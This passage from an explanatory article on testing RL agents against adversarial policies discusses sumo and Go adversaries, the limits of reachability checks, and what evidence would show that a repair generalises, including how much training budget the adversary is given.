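Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for small changes in the adversary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary's action probabilities change by at most ε in every state (in total variation distance), the policy's expected return changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95, returns can range from 0 to 20. The bound is 8 when ε = 0.01 and 40 when ε = 0.05, so it is useful only when the new adversary behaves almost exactly like the old one.

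They also tested the method with neural networks, in a simulated sumo game between robots. They used PPO to train a new attacker against each finished policy. The attacker did worst against the policy trained with an adversary that learned faster than it did, and better against policies trained by self-play or with an adversary that learned at the same speed. This is better evidence of generalisation than a test on stored scenes, but it only compares the methods and does not show that the best policy was safe.

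### Whether a reachability check settles the matter

On a problem as small as the grid, a reachability check is better evidence that a repair generalises than any number of training runs. A fresh adversary is only one attempt to find a failure, but a check that allows the adversary any legal move covers all its strategies. If the check gives the repaired agent a collision probability of 0, no replay, new case or fresh adversary can produce a collision under the same rules.

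However, the result covers only the adversaries in the model. If the model's adversary moves one cell per step, the check does not rule out a collision with one that moves two cells, or with a pair of adversaries. In the highway experiment, a check that limited the front car to 30 metres per second would have missed the collisions of the car trained by reinforcement learning.

The model must also distinguish all the states that matter, as the errors from merged states showed. Large problems have too many states to model in full. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, though many are illegal. Gleave and colleagues gave a similar reason for training adversaries, since the formal methods they knew of worked only in simple environments with low-dimensional disturbances.

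The third limit is that an agent can satisfy a property such as "never collide" by keeping away from everyone and never reaching the goal, so the developer also has to check whether it reaches the goal. A repair changes the policy, so a result for the old policy does not carry over to the new one.

A fresh adversary is still useful after a check because it can expose mistakes in the model. If the adversary causes a simulator collision that the check had ruled out, the model is wrong.

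### What a convincing test would measure

To show that a repair generalises, a developer would need to report at least the following, for the policy before and after the repair:

- the failure rate on the original cases and on new ones kept out of the repair, with the number of episodes;
- the failure rate against several fresh adversaries, including the worst result and not only the average;
- the failure rate against another kind of adversary and in a changed environment;
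- the share of the remaining failures that were avoidable, and the rule used to decide this;
- success, time-outs and speed on the ordinary task;
- the model, property and time limit of any reachability check;
- the adversary's observations, actions, reward and training budget.

The training budget matters because a repair may only delay the adversary. Suppose a tester trains adversaries of the same kind against both policies and gets these collision rates:

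| Adversary's training steps | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 0% |
| 5 million | 90% | 2% |
| 20 million | 95% | 35% |
| 100 million | 95% | 90% |

A tester who stopped training the adversary at 5 million steps would report that the repair had removed almost all collisions. After 100 million steps, the repair has removed hardly any, although the adversary needs 20 times as much training to reach a collision rate of 90 per cent. The results in Go also depended on the adversary's training budget. The separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary from the ninth round won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, but it had used more than five times as much computing and had started from the adversaries of earlier rounds.

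Making an attack require 20 times as much training may be enough to stop a deliberate attacker with limited resources. The amount of training is a weak guide to the risk of accidents, though, because other drivers don't need to train to do something unusual. A developer who is worried about accidents also needs to estimate how often the remaining failures would occur in ordinary traffic.
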